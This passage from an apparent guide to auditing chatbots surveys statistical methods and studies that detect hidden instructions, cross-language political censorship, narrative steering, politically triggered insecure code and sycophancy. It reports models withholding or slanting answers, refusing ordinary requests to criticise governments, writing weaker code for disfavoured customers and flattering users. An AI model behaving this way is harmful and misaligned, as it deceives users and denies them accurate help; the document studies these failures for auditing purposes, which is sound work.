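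Asking better questions can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Kaur gives the example of a test that gives a positive result 90% of the time if the problem exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. One negative result lowers the odds that the problem exists by a factor of nine. If the behaviour appears once in 1,000 answers with the problem and once in 2,000 without it, the same reduction takes about 4,400 answers, none of which show the behaviour.

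The number of queries needed rises as a behaviour gets rarer, and how quickly it rises depends on how much the behaviour resembles ordinary output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) works this out for a related problem, detecting when companies that resell access to language models secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Its method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, which each model produces with its own biases, and looks for answers that the advertised model would rarely give.

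Let ε be the share of requests that go to the cheaper model. If that model's answers are distinctive, the auditor only has to wait for one to appear, and the number of queries needed grows as 1/ε. If both models give similar answers in different proportions, the auditor has to detect a small shift in an average. The shift is proportional to ε, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, so the number needed grows as 1/ε². Halving ε doubles the number of queries needed in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

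The same arithmetic applies if ε is the share of answers that a hidden instruction changes. In the table, the distinctive behaviour never appears without the instruction, while the ordinary behaviour appears in 20% of answers even without it. Both columns use 80% power.

| Answers changed by the instruction | Distinctive behaviour: answers from the product | Ordinary behaviour: answers from each of two groups |
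|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | 8 | 80 |
| 10 in 100 | 16 | 290 |
| 5 in 100 | 32 | 1,090 |
| 2.5 in 100 | 64 | 4,200 |

The experiments with commercial models were consistent with the case that needs fewer queries for many pairs of models. With one of the probes, IRIS needed about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to distinguish honest services from ones that diverted 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests. But 54 of the 272 pairs were too similar for the method to separate reliably, and many of these were closely related models from the same developer.

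A chatbot with a hidden instruction runs on the same model as its honest version would, so its general style is unlikely to reveal the instruction. Fewer queries are enough only if the instruction produces content that an honest chatbot would almost never write, such as a claim that competitors invented the fine against the owner's plant. An answer that left out the fine wouldn't stand out, because honest answers also omit details. Where possible, the auditor should write questions that force the chatbot to choose between a normal answer and a very odd one.

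The auditor also has to show that the odd answer is rare elsewhere. The false positive rate over 64 queries stays below 5% only if an honest product gives that answer less than 0.08% of the time. Showing this with reference models would take about 3,800 answers, with the odd answer never appearing. The savings in the distinctive column are therefore mainly in queries to the suspected product, which is often the one with usage limits.

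### Testing many languages and topics

An auditor who tests 11 topics in 11 languages makes 121 comparisons. At the 5% level, about six would appear significant by chance even if the product had no hidden instructions, and the probability of at least one false positive would be over 99%. Reporting only the most striking result would make such a product appear to have hidden instructions.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the 121 tests then needs a p-value below 0.05/121, or about 0.0004. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 rises to about 3.53, and the number of answers needed to tell 19% from 27.2% rises from 410 to about 1,000 per group.

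The auditor can use a less strict method and control the false discovery rate, as Kumar did. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/121, the second with 0.05 × 2/121, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. This method finds more real effects and is reasonable for choosing products to investigate, but it is too lenient to support a public accusation against one company.

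It often makes sense to test in two stages. The auditor first screens all 121 combinations with a few queries each, then retests the few that look suspicious with new questions and corrects only for the number of retests. The second stage matters because the first picks out chance differences as well as real ones. In one screen for political censorship, the results did not hold up with more prompts.

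### Monitoring a product over time

A publisher could add a hidden instruction months after an audit, for example just before a court case about the owner's plants. Regular checks would help to detect this. Kröger and Barkett's test is useful for these checks because earlier answers in the same language provide the baseline. But each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm.

The problem becomes severe when software repeats a test after each new answer. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, did this with a standard test at the 5% level on streams of scores in which nothing changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of them. The test limits false alarms to 5% only when it is run once, on an amount of data fixed in advance.

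Sequential tests remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. It works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and each new pair of answers multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can stop and report a change as soon as the stake reaches 20.

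In a simple version for refusals, the auditor would put the same question to the current chatbot and to a saved baseline model. The auditor multiplies the stake by 1.3 if only the current chatbot refuses and by 0.7 if only the baseline refuses. Otherwise the stake stays the same. When both models refuse equally often, the gains and losses balance out on average. If the current chatbot alone refused twelve questions and the baseline alone refused none, the stake would rise to 23 and trigger the alarm.

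Richter and colleagues used a small neural network to choose the bets. They tried the test on three open-weight models after removing their safety training, and measured how toxic the answers were. The test typically needed hundreds of prompts. For Llama 3 8B, it detected almost 80% of the least altered versions within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. The researchers also added a tolerance setting that ignores changes below a chosen size, which would reduce alarms about typos and routine updates.

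The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) remains valid even if the auditor chooses each question after reading the previous answers. This suits an investigation that starts with pollution in general and narrows to one plant. With an ordinary test, the auditor would have to discard the exploratory answers and start again with new questions.

Long-running audits also depend on the judge model staying the same. If its developer updates it, refusal rates can appear to change even though the chatbot hasn't. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and has the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Any change in those scores must come from the judge. In 60 simulated runs with a real update from one Gemini model to another, this method identified the judge as the cause every time. For an audit across languages,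 the fixed set should include answers in each language, since an update could make the judge stricter in Hungarian but not in German.

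## What comparisons between languages show about political censorship

Political censorship is a good test of comparisons between languages, because researchers already know a lot about what some models aren't supposed to say. In 2023 China introduced rules that require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. As Pan and Xu explain, services that can influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government before release. In 2024, 238 services did so.

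An auditor can use these rules to work out which topics to ask about, but not whether a company complies through its system prompt, its training or its filters.

### Bard and Vladimir Putin

In an early study, *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked three American chatbots (ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini) about Putin's government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. For comparison, they also asked about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search returned the relevant information. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked data from the Russian technology company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities.

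This looks as if Google was enforcing Russian censorship, but a safeguard against false claims could have had the same effect. The chatbots made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, which would have given Google a reason to restrict political answers in those languages. Google has long since replaced these models, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

### Fourteen models in six languages

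In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed a much larger set of 156,486 answers. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. Each model received the prompt in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported.

The researchers distinguished hard censorship (refusals and error messages) from soft censorship (omissions). They counted an omission when an answer left out something, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models mentioned.

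About 3.3% of the answers were refusals. Two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused very often in Russian, which would make sense if their developers had tailored them to a domestic audience. But YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. There is no obvious reason for a French company like Mistral to censor answers for Arabic speakers in particular. Some refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person, so gaps in knowledge may explain part of the pattern.

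Who a question was about predicted refusals better than the language it was asked in. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people from China, and the Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Noels and colleagues reported refusals by language and by birthplace separately, so their results don't show whether DeepSeek refused questions about Chinese politicians more often in Chinese than in other languages.

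The form of a refusal can also suggest where it came from. An error message or a canned reply probably comes from a filter outside the model, while a refusal in varied wording probably comes from the model's training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. YandexGPT and GigaChat gave canned replies. When asked about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT replied in Russian that there were many websites on the topic and linked to a search page.

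Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. Counting refusals would have missed these omissions. However, the evidence that they were deliberate is weak. For accusations of crimes and efforts to fight them, the models reached 80% agreement on only 9 of 57 people born in China. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and short answers leave out more of everything. Most of the 14 models were Western, so the standard for what an answer should contain was mostly Western too.

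### The same topics in English and Chinese

Frank compared the two languages more directly. He ran open-weight models himself and asked them about eight subjects that are sensitive in China. Each English prompt had a counterpart about a similar Western event. These are his results for eight of the models, with steering scores from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Steering score of other Chinese answers |
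|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 (Zhipu) | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

Every model scored about 1 on the Western counterparts. So a Qwen model that gave the Communist Party's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre could write a neutral history of the Kent State shootings.

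GLM-Z1 showed the clearest difference between languages. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals, since it had answered such questions in English. The two Qwen3.5 models also steered their answers in English, so comparing languages might reveal little about them.

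The English and Chinese refusal rates in the table come from different sets of prompts. The 32 English prompts ranged from neutral to provocative, with eight at each of four levels. The 16 Chinese prompts all came from the two most provocative levels. If provocative wording makes a model refuse more often, the Chinese rate will be higher for that reason alone.

This doesn't matter for the GLM models, Phi-4 or DeepSeek, because they refused none of the English prompts. It could matter a great deal for Qwen3-8B, which refused 4 of the 32 English prompts (12.5%). If all four refusals were responses to the 16 sharpest prompts, its English rate on those would be 25%, the same as in Chinese. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same recalculation could make the English rate twice the Chinese one.

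### Why the gap would also implicate Microsoft

Phi-4 comes from an American company with no known reason to censor Chinese politics, yet its refusal rates are identical to those of the two GLM models. An auditor who looked only at the gap between languages would have to accuse all three or none. (Frank's paper also gives a count of 4 refusals out of 16 for both Phi-4 and GLM-Z1, which would be 25%, but the two models still match.)

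The small sample is part of the problem, since a rate of 18.8% is only three refusals in 16 prompts. If the model answered all 16 prompts in English, only three pairs differ, and under a sign-flip test all three would differ in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

Human reviewers judged 88% of the Chinese answers from GLM-4, a Chinese model, to be accurate and none to be propaganda. They judged only 34% of those from Phi-4, an American model, to be accurate and 59% to be evasive. On these prompts, the Chinese model gave Chinese speakers more information than the American one. Phi-4 is a small model, and poor Chinese could explain some of the evasion.

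Frank attributes Phi-4's refusals to ordinary safety training, because they came in response to hostile prompts, such as one that called Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. He reports that Chinese models refuse even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. An auditor can use this difference to separate the two explanations by varying the topic and the intensity of the wording independently. If all the questions are in Chinese, the expected patterns are:

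| Cause | Neutral question, sensitive topic | Provocative question, sensitive topic | Provocative question, Western topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against the topic | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| General caution about hostile wording | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Poor Chinese | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails |

Frank's data fill in only the middle column. He didn't ask any neutral questions in Chinese, so his data can't show whether Phi-4 or the GLM models would refuse them. He also had no Chinese versions of the Western prompts, so we can't calculate a difference in differences from his results. His explanation of Phi-4 is plausible, but confirming it would require running all 64 prompts in Chinese instead of 16.

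### From 8 prompts to 32

Frank also screened 46 models from 28 developers, 38 of which returned usable data. For each he measured how much more often it censored the Chinese topics than their Western counterparts. He began with 8 prompts of each kind and then repeated the screen with 32. Some of the results changed completely:

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | +88 points | +9 points |
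| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | −50 points | +74 points |

An auditor who stopped at eight prompts would have accused Moonshot of heavy political censorship and concluded that Baidu's model censored Western topics more than Chinese ones.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for changes this large, although Frank attributes them to the small sample, in which one answer out of eight moves the result by 12.5 points. If Kimi-K2 treated only 9% of the Chinese topics differently, the probability of it doing so on seven out of eight independent prompts would be less than one in a million. The first eight prompts may have been unusually similar to each other or unlike the later ones, or something else in the test may have changed between the two runs.

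With 32 prompts, 29 of the 38 models had gaps within 10 points of zero. Four had gaps above 20 points, including Amazon's Nova at 38. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible. Like Phi-4, Nova shows that a model can look censored even when no law requires censorship.

This screen compared topics, not languages. A difference in differences between languages would need even more prompts.

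### Steering instead of refusing

Frank found that Qwen shifted from refusal to narrative steering over three generations. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1 of the 16 Chinese prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 4, and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none. The steering score rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5.00. Someone who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models.

Frank's numbers are too small to establish a trend, and refusals rose before they fell. Human reviewers also found propaganda in 94% of the Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest of the four models, so steering was already the main form of control in 2024. The later models mostly dropped the remaining refusals.

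Better evidence for the shift comes from models that can interpret images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 answers from nine such models. In most of the tests, the model described a politically sensitive photograph. In others it received only the name of a person or event. A judge model then marked each answer for refusal and, separately, for whether it promoted the government's account. The four Qwen models gave 2,412 answers each:

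| Model | Refused | Promoted the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The models also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture, so Alibaba's policy may not be the only cause. But the increase in steering is large, and steered answers are easy to miss. In one answer, the model called a column of tanks on the avenue near Tiananmen Square a "military parade". A search for typical refusal phrases found only 4.6% of the steered answers.

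Three human experts agreed with each other much less often about steering than about refusals. When the main judge model reported steering, most of the experts agreed 86% of the time, but the model found only 44% of the cases that most of them identified. The true rates of steering are therefore probably higher than the measured rates.

A Russian example shows how a model can refuse to answer in one language and steer its answers in another. Euronews (2026) reported on a study by the research organisation Policy Genome, which asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims. According to an article in The Kyiv Independent by the researcher who ran the test, Yandex's assistant, Alice, refused 86% of the English questions and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers, which is probably six out of seven in each case. The sample is tiny, but an auditor who measured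 only refusals would have concluded that Alice was much more open in Russian.

### What a refusal count misses in Chinese

Liu and colleagues found something similar on a much larger scale when they tested four Chinese-developed models. In English, refusal rates for political requests set in China and those set abroad differed by about 62 percentage points. In Chinese, the gap was about 20 points.

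The models appear far stricter about Chinese politics when they speak to foreigners, partly because a refusal count records deflections, such as pointing the user to official channels, as help. The models deflect in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as withheld help widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English. AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers, and the researchers describe this coding as preliminary.

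In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues found a political restriction that a comparison between languages can't detect, because it is almost equally strong in English and Chinese. They found it by changing the request instead of the language. The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, by 27.1 percentage points in English and 29.2 in Chinese. In English, this difference appeared even when the planned activity supported the government, with refusals rising from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors had the same priority, tolerating some criticism but suppressing posts that could bring people together, so the restriction has a recognisable political purpose.

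### Training data as a rival explanation

These studies show that several models treat politically sensitive subjects differently from comparable subjects, and that this difference can depend on the language of the question. They provide much less evidence about the cause.

Pan and Xu tested whether training data could explain the refusals. If censored or slanted Chinese text were the cause, models should refuse more in Chinese than in English. All the models they tested in both languages did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese developers and others. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. The gap between developers was much smaller on the less sensitive questions.

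This makes it unlikely that Chinese-language data is the whole explanation, but the data could still play a large role. A Chinese developer also chooses its own training data, and Waight and colleagues found that a slant learned from Chinese text can carry over into English answers. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals, ChatGLM, was a version from before the 2023 rules took effect. That is consistent with the rules having increased censorship, although Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness.

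In Yang and colleagues' experiment, language mattered about as much as the developer's country. The models promoted the Chinese government's account at these rates:

| Models | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Increase in points | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven from China | 7.1% | 18.7% | 11.6 | 3.0 times |
| Two from elsewhere | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.8 | 4.2 times |

Subtracting the increase for the non-Chinese models leaves 6.8 points, but an auditor could be wrong to attribute these to Chinese censorship, because switching to Chinese changed the odds at least as much for the non-Chinese models as for the Chinese ones. The two non-Chinese models came from Meta and Mistral, which have no obvious reason to promote Beijing's views to Chinese speakers. Slanted Chinese training data more naturally explains their shift, and it could also explain the similar shift in the Chinese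 models.

The Chinese models' higher rates in both languages still need an explanation. The gap between the two groups was about four times as large on sensitive images as on harmless ones, which suggests that the Chinese models' developers did something specific to political content. But this result was statistically significant with only one of the two judge models. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use a gap between languages to separate the effect of the original training data from that of later training.

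Looking inside a model is of limited help. Frank identified an internal signal for political sensitivity in four models and removed it to see whether they would answer freely. Across GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began to confuse events, for example describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. GLM-Z1's accurate English answers are more convincing evidence that a model can contain information that it withholds in Chinese.

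### Intent

Even a clear pattern of withholding doesn't prove that somebody intended it. Noels and colleagues say that outsiders often can't assess intent, so their use of the word "censorship" doesn't imply that the withholding was deliberate.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese-developed models could make a distinction that censorship requires, between criticising the government and organising people. In English, the models had refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. The researchers then asked the models only to classify the requests, this time in Chinese. Three of the four models did so without refusing, and they recognised that 95% of the purely critical requests did not involve organising. These models could tell the two kinds of request apart, but they often refused to help with either.

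This rules out one innocent explanation, but others remain. A developer may have made its model overcautious because the penalties for allowing forbidden content are severe. Safety training on other subjects may have affected how the model handles politics, or the training data may be responsible. American models also refused requests set in China more often than those set elsewhere, refusing 22.9% of them compared with 0% of those set in foreign democracies.

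Frank ran the open-weight models outside any operator's product, and GLM-Z1 still answered in English and refused in Chinese. A news chatbot built on that model could show the same gap even if the company added nothing about politics to the system prompt. To attribute the gap to the company, an auditor would need to compare the chatbot with the underlying model, much as researchers have compared DeepSeek's hosted service with its downloadable weights.

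## Varying the persona, the wording or the stated context

An instruction that depends on who is asking, or on a particular word in the question, can act equally in every language. Suppose the publisher of the news chatbot told it to withhold information about the owner's plants only from people who say they are journalists. An auditor who posed as an ordinary reader would get normal answers in both Hungarian and German. To find this instruction, the auditor has to keep the question the same and change something else:

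| What the auditor changes | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (what users say about themselves) | "I'm a journalist" or "I'm a teacher" | A rule for one type of user |
| Wording | "Where can I complain?" or "My lawyer asked where I can complain" | A rule that a word or topic triggers, such as WhatsApp's |
| Stated context | A summary for the owner's company or for a competitor | A rule about a named organisation |

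### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Three computer scientists proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A number and its negative have the same square, so if the program returns different results for them, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the right answer. The rule that the two results must match is called a metamorphic relation. For the news chatbot, one relation might be that an answer about the plant should contain the same facts whoever asks.

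In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a tool that applies 36 such relations to language models. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using tasks such as rating the sentiment of a text. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and Terragni reports rates of up to 80% for individual relations.

Most of these failures have nothing to do with hidden aims. In one test, GPT-4o made a mistake that nobody has a reason to instruct a model to make. It read that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say which features glaciers themselves form. It correctly answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the tool added random spaces to the text.

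The test also causes some failures. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and the tool can treat two acceptable answers as different. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, about 62% were real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

An auditor should therefore expect many violations from an honest chatbot and check whether they mostly disadvantage one persona. Suppose the journalist and the teacher each ask 100 questions, and in 18 cases only one of them learns about the fine for the spill. If each misses it nine times, the chatbot is probably just inconsistent. If the journalist misses it 17 times and the teacher once, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 7,000 audits.

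### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether the security of a model's code depends on the customer. The company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, then added one of 121 context phrases, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each combination of task and phrase five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The phrases had no bearing on the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the security of the code.

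DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added contextual phrase. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

DeepSeek's model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model itself, without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the weights, not from a filter or an operator's instruction.

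The evidence for less secure code is weaker than the evidence for refusals. Each phrase produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the p-value is about 0.03. With 121 phrases, about six would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none had any effect. Comparing the same tasks with and without the phrase could give stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike reports only that several phrases had statistically significant effects, without p-values or the rates for most phrases.

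A model judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that one person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect, so the judge could distort the result if it made different errors with and without the phrase, for example if "Tibet" appeared in the code's comments and influenced the judge too.

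For Western models, CrowdStrike also published only the rates without the phrases, which Lawfare gives as 16% for one model. Readers therefore can't check whether these models also got worse with the Tibet phrase.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have given words like "Uyghurs" bad associations, which made the model behave worse on unrelated tasks. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. That finding fits bad associations better than a plan to sabotage Tibetans or Uyghurs.

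CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells security software and its post ends by offering a free trial. Adam Meyers, its head of counter adversary operations, went further than the post in remarks published by Cyber Daily. He called a model whose performance changes with geopolitics a supply-chain risk and a "Loyal Language Model", although the experiment doesn't establish loyalty to anyone.

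### Attempts to find the same effect

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a colleague tried four approaches. They tested two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, first with a judge that gave grades and then with yes-or-no questions. They also tested the model's general coding ability and ran 282 prompts from a security benchmark that doesn't need a model judge. None of the four showed a noticeable difference.

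This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per phrase, a test would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The graded judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable without any phrase, which left little room for an increase. The researchers acknowledge in the post that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment.

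*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether non-political context affects the code that models write. Models were given nine coding tasks, described either neutrally or as work for one of eight sectors, including defence and nuclear power. Six models produced usable code. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the sector programs, a difference that was not statistically significant. No single sector differed significantly from neutral either. However, for a single sector, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more, so it can't rule out an effect as large as CrowdStrike's.

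It also shows how easily a new context can change the task. The realistic sector prompts left out the function specification and worked example included in the neutral prompts, and three of the nine were for a different operation. When the researchers changed only the terminology, the gap shrank from 2.7 to 0.8 points. An auditor should likewise add a persona in one sentence and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

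Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The company, a US government contractor, compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%.

These percentages compare a request for a US agency with one that names no customer, so they don't show whether naming any other government would have had the same effect. The samples are also small. According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 of them because of refusals. That would be fewer than eight scored answers per combination if they were spread evenly over the five models and 27 context phrases, and the appendix reports no significance tests. Refusals can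 also bias the comparison if a model refuses different tasks for different customers, because the remaining code then comes from a different mix of tasks.

In some tests, Booz Allen replaced the short phrase with a longer persona. The American persona worked on classified systems and had to meet named US security standards, while the neutral one didn't mention security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the security of generated code, warns that security-themed text alone can change a model's output.

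Booz Allen's best control was to write pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese models always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version. Yet Booz Allen's chart shows an average refusal rate of 8% or less on China-related tasks for at least one Chinese model. The company acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the code flaws on purpose, but recommends that the US government ban the models. It also promotes its own tools for evaluating them.

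*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by Hirundo, a company that modifies Chinese models to remove their political alignment. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times and attacked each working app with ready-made exploits, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one.

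That 19% is a relative increase. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, about 60% of the American contractor's would be. With Hirundo's 190 apps per customer, that difference would be borderline significant, and if fewer apps were hackable, the same relative increase would not be significant. All the apps also came from a single task. Still, this is the best designed of the three company studies, because it compares two customers who differ only in nationality. Its figure for Qwen3-Coder is far below Booz Allen's 130%, although the two studies measured different things.

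### Crossing personal details with language

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, varied personal details and language in the same experiment. They gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (immediate specialised response). Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version might add that a person wore Islamic dress or that the suspect was a Black man, or change a man to a woman. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model in each language, English and Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers.

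When a call described violence in progress, the details moved the priority by only 0.015 levels on average. In more ambiguous calls, such as one about an abandoned bag, the average shift was 0.207 levels. An auditor should therefore include questions that leave the chatbot some discretion, because a question with only one plausible answer can hide a bias.

| Detail | Average shift in English | Average shift in Mandarin | Correlation between languages |
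|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.453 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.295 |

These averages don't reflect the direction of each shift. The averages across all three details are almost equal, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin, but gender mattered about twice as much in Mandarin and race about twice as much in English.

The correlations measure how well a shift in English predicts the shift in Mandarin for the same model and scenario. Squaring them gives the share of the variation that is common to both languages, which is 31% for religion, 21% for race and 9% for gender. The results of a gender bias test in English are therefore a weak predictor of how the same models treat the same scenarios in Mandarin.

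Low correlations don't show that a model follows different rules in the two languages, because random variation also lowers them. In Kumar's study of stereotypes, merely rewording the English items reduced the correlation to 0.48. Guey and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for reworded English calls. The Mandarin calls also had Chinese locations and institutions, so the setting changed along with the language. Most shifts were close to zero, so a few extreme ones can strongly affect the correlation.

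One of the extreme shifts is more likely to come from training than from a hidden instruction, though it looks very much like the effect of an instruction. When a caller reported a man standing near a monument with a backpack, signs that he was Muslim made Claude Sonnet 4.6 lower the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin. The researchers had written the system prompt themselves, and it told the model to consider only the incident. Several models also lowered the priority when a caller said that the man following them was Black, and the researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for racial bias.

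The significance tests for individual models probably overstate the certainty of these results. The 30 runs used ten different openings and closings three times each at a temperature of zero, so they are closer to ten independent answers than to 30.

### Adaptation and flattery

Even when a chatbot clearly treats two personas differently, it may simply be adapting to the user. Someone who says they left school at 15 may get a shorter, simpler answer, and someone who gives their nationality may get advice about their own country's laws. Models also tend to agree with users' stated opinions, which researchers call sycophancy, so a conservative and a socialist may get different answers to the same political question.

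Sycophancy has a predictable direction, which an auditor can check with two opposite personas. Suppose the chatbot mentions the fine against the owner's plant in these shares of its answers:

| Persona | Answers that mention the fine |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Critic of the company | 75% |
| Supporter of the company | 45% |
| Journalist | 15% |

The critic and the supporter each get more of what they would probably like to hear, and their average is 60%, the same as for users without a persona. Flattery explains this well, but it doesn't explain the journalist's 15%, since there is no obvious reason to think a journalist would rather not hear about a fine.

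An instruction to please the company's supporters would look like flattery in this table. To tell them apart, the auditor can have critics and supporters of the competitor ask about the competitor's plant. Flattery should produce a similar gap there, while an instruction that protects only the owner should not. This is the same difference-in-differences comparison as before, with persona in place of language. Reference models help here too, because a chatbot that adapts to the persona no more than they do gives little cause for suspicion.

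Varying the persona's stated education requires an extra check, because a simplified answer may leave out the fine along with other details. The auditor can count how many other facts the answer omits. If answers to the person who left school at 15 still cover the plant's filters, workforce and history but never mention the fine, simplification is a poor explanation for the omission.

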